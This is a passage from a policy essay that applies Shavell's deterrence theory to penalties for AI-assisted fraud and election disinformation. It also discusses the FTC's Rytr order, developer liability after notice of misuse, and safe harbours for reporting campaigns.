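The rules differ because most offenders don't have $500,000. A caller with $20,000 can lose at most that under the harm-based rule, an average of $40 a call. Each call brings in an average of $1,000, so a rational fraudster would keep dialling. The act-based rule still deters him because he can pay the $5,000. Shavell treats this as a general advantage of act-based rules, because the offender needs only enough money to cover the expected harm.

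The advantage of act-based fines shrinks when one person makes many attempts, which AI makes easy. If the caller makes a hundred calls and finding one leads an investigator to the rest, the fines add up to $500,000, and he is as unable to pay as before. Fines alone cannot control someone like that, so he must also face prison and the loss of his accounts.

The $5,000 fine also only makes the caller break even, since he expects to gain $1,000 a call and pay $1,000 in fines. The fine can be set higher, because nobody loses anything valuable if fraudsters make fewer calls. High fines are a problem when they deter useful activities, such as running a factory that sometimes pollutes. According to Shavell, a fine above the harm does not discourage desirable acts under a fault-based rule, as long as the authorities correctly identify which acts are undesirable.

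### The probability nobody has

The act-based fine depends on the assumption that one call in a hundred succeeds. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the fine should be $500, and if it is one in twenty, $25,000. For phone scams, banks and police could estimate the figure from their records of calls and payments. Shavell acknowledges that an act-based rule requires more information than a harm-based one, because the authority needs to know the probability of harm and the size of a harm it may never have seen. Shavell (1990), in *Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts*, advises courts with imperfect knowledge to obtain information about how likely the attempt was to succeed.

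For the false polling date, there may be no such information to obtain. Depending on the assumption, ten thousand texts might be expected to prevent a tenth of a vote or 3,000 votes. A lost vote also has no price. Even if a legislature valued each one at $1,000 and investigators caught one sender in five, the formula would put the correct fine somewhere between $500 and $15 million, a range too wide to help a judge.

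Shavell is useful here because he judges attempts by the type of act. Sticking pins in a doll to kill an enemy never works, so there is little reason to punish it. Shooting at an enemy usually kills, so the law should punish someone who shoots a dummy he mistakes for his enemy, even though that shot could not have hurt anyone. Sending voters a false date is like shooting the dummy. A court can conclude that official-looking lies about polling dates are a dangerous type of message without knowing what happened to these ten thousand people.

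His main argument for punishing failed attempts less is that failure can be evidence that the act was less dangerous than it looked, for example because the poisoner used too small a dose. That argument also does not apply when nobody can tell whether the texts kept anyone at home, because nobody knows whether the attempt failed. This removes one reason for a lower penalty but does not justify a higher one.

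Legislatures usually deal with the missing probability by fixing a *tariff*, a set sum for each violation. The FCC, for example, started from $1,000 for each fake Biden call. A legislature that sets a tariff is still guessing, but it considers a whole class of cases rather than leaving the guess to a judge in one case, and people know the amount in advance. If a successful attempt would cause a $500,000 loss, a $5,000 tariff would be ten times too high if one attempt in a thousand succeeds and five times too low if one in twenty does. For deliberate deception, it is safer to set the tariff too high than too low.

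A fixed tariff carries some risk because courts and agencies sometimes punish the wrong person. If 5 percent of the people who pay a $50,000 tariff were satirists or volunteers who got the voting date wrong by mistake, many honest people would stop sending voting reminders. People also expect a punishment to fit the act. Shavell gives the example of littering, for which a fine of $10 or $20 seems fair, even if a court would have to charge $200 to make up for litterers who are never caught.

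The unit a penalty is based on matters at least as much as the amount. At $1,000 a message, ten thousand texts would cost the sender $10 million, while a fake video watched by a million people could count as a single $1,000 violation. The $60 million verdict against TransUnion also came from multiplying a sum by the number of people, most of whose files the company never sent to third parties. A better penalty would start with a base sum for the campaign and add to it for facts that investigators can prove, such as the number of recipients, a forged sender or a second batch after a warning. At $10,000 a campaign plus $1 a recipient, the sender of the texts would owe $20,000. Those figures are as arbitrary as any others, but a court could apply them without guessing how anybody voted.

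### When a developer should answer for a user

If a penalty makes a developer withdraw a chatbot feature, the chatbot's millions of lawful users lose it. Lies told with the chatbot have no value worth protecting. This is a reason to hold users strictly to account for deliberate deception and to hold developers liable only when they are at fault. Finding fault takes more information because, according to Shavell, the authority must weigh the benefits of the activity as well as the probability and size of the harm.

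The FTC has tried a stricter approach and abandoned it. In September 2024 it sued Rytr, which sold AI writing tools, over a feature that could generate false product reviews. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the complaint accused Rytr of unfairness and of providing the "means and instrumentalities" for other people's deception. Rytr accepted an order barring it from offering the service.

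In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It cited President Trump's AI Action Plan, which tells it to review orders that burden innovation, and found that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". The law firm Alston & Bird summarises the FTC's reasoning as requiring evidence of fraud or tangible consumer harm before it prohibits a whole category of lawful AI. In *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, Hogan Lovells expects the agency to demand evidence of consumer harm before it brings unfairness claims.

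The FTC need not find an injured customer to act against a shop that publishes fake reviews, but it now wants evidence of harm before it restricts the company that made the writing tool. That distinction is sensible for a tool with many uses. It is harder to defend if it protects a product that is good for little except deception, and a writing tool with a special setting for customer reviews is a borderline case. The agency's current leaders adopted this position under a presidential policy, and no court has ruled on it. A later Commission could return to the older theory.

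The potential for misuse is a weak ground for liability, but specific knowledge of misuse is a much better one. Every developer knows that some of its users lie, and if that counted as notice, every developer would be liable for all misuse. But suppose a county election office writes to the developer on Friday, enclosing the false notice and evidence that a particular account produced it. If the account is still producing new versions on Monday and nobody at the company has looked at it, the developer has made its own choice not to act. A legislature could penalise that delay without establishing how many people the notice kept from voting.

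Such a rule would need protection against abuse, because a campaign could send false complaints to get an opponent's account closed just before an election. A complaint should have to identify the content and explain its link to the account. A developer should owe nothing if it investigates promptly and makes a reasonable decision to leave the account open, even if that decision turns out to be wrong.

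Negligence is the natural claim against a developer that ignored cheap precautions, but only people who suffered a loss can win. If the clerk had paid, the company could argue that the voice-cloning developer should have checked whose voice it was copying. The company would still have to show that the check would have prevented the loss, and the developer would reply that the fraudster could have used another tool. When nobody can prove a loss, it is better for a regulator to enforce a written rule that requires particular precautions. Lingo Telecom's settlement over caller ID rules is an example.

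### Fines that punish looking

Making developers pay for each recorded attempt by a user would discourage them from looking for misuse. Of the two developers that each faced 2,000 attempts a year, the careful one found 1,600 and would owe $8 million at $5,000 per recorded attempt. The careless one found 200 and would owe $1 million. The careful developer could save $7 million a year by searching as little as the careless one.

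If OpenAI had to pay for each case of misuse it reported, it could hardly be expected to keep volunteering cases like Data Center Bandwagon. Such a rule would therefore remove the evidence it depends on.

One remedy is a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects people who meet stated conditions from liability. A developer that promptly reports a campaign and closes the accounts involved would not face a penalty for that attempt. The protection should not cover losses that a victim can prove or accounts that the developer knowingly left open, since a company could otherwise avoid liability just by filing reports. It should also be limited to deployed campaigns and new methods, because regulators would otherwise receive too many reports of refused prompts.

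Hiding a campaign would then need a separate penalty, which regulators could set using Shavell's rule. Suppose reporting a campaign costs a developer $50,000 in staff time, legal advice and bad publicity, and outsiders discover one concealed campaign in five. The fine for concealment must exceed $50,000 / 0.2, or $250,000, for reporting to be cheaper. Unlike the fine for a false polling date, this one depends on quantities people can estimate, because a company knows roughly what a report costs and regulators can count the campaigns that journalists and other platforms expose.

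A safe harbour does nothing about developers that never look for misuse, since they have nothing to report or conceal. A regulator could test these developers with planted attempts. If testers send 200 realistic requests for fake election notices and a company's staff recognise only 20, the regulator could order improvements and fine the company if the next test goes no better. Careless companies would then pay more than careful ones. A company would find it hard to excuse a score that low, although a high score would prove little.
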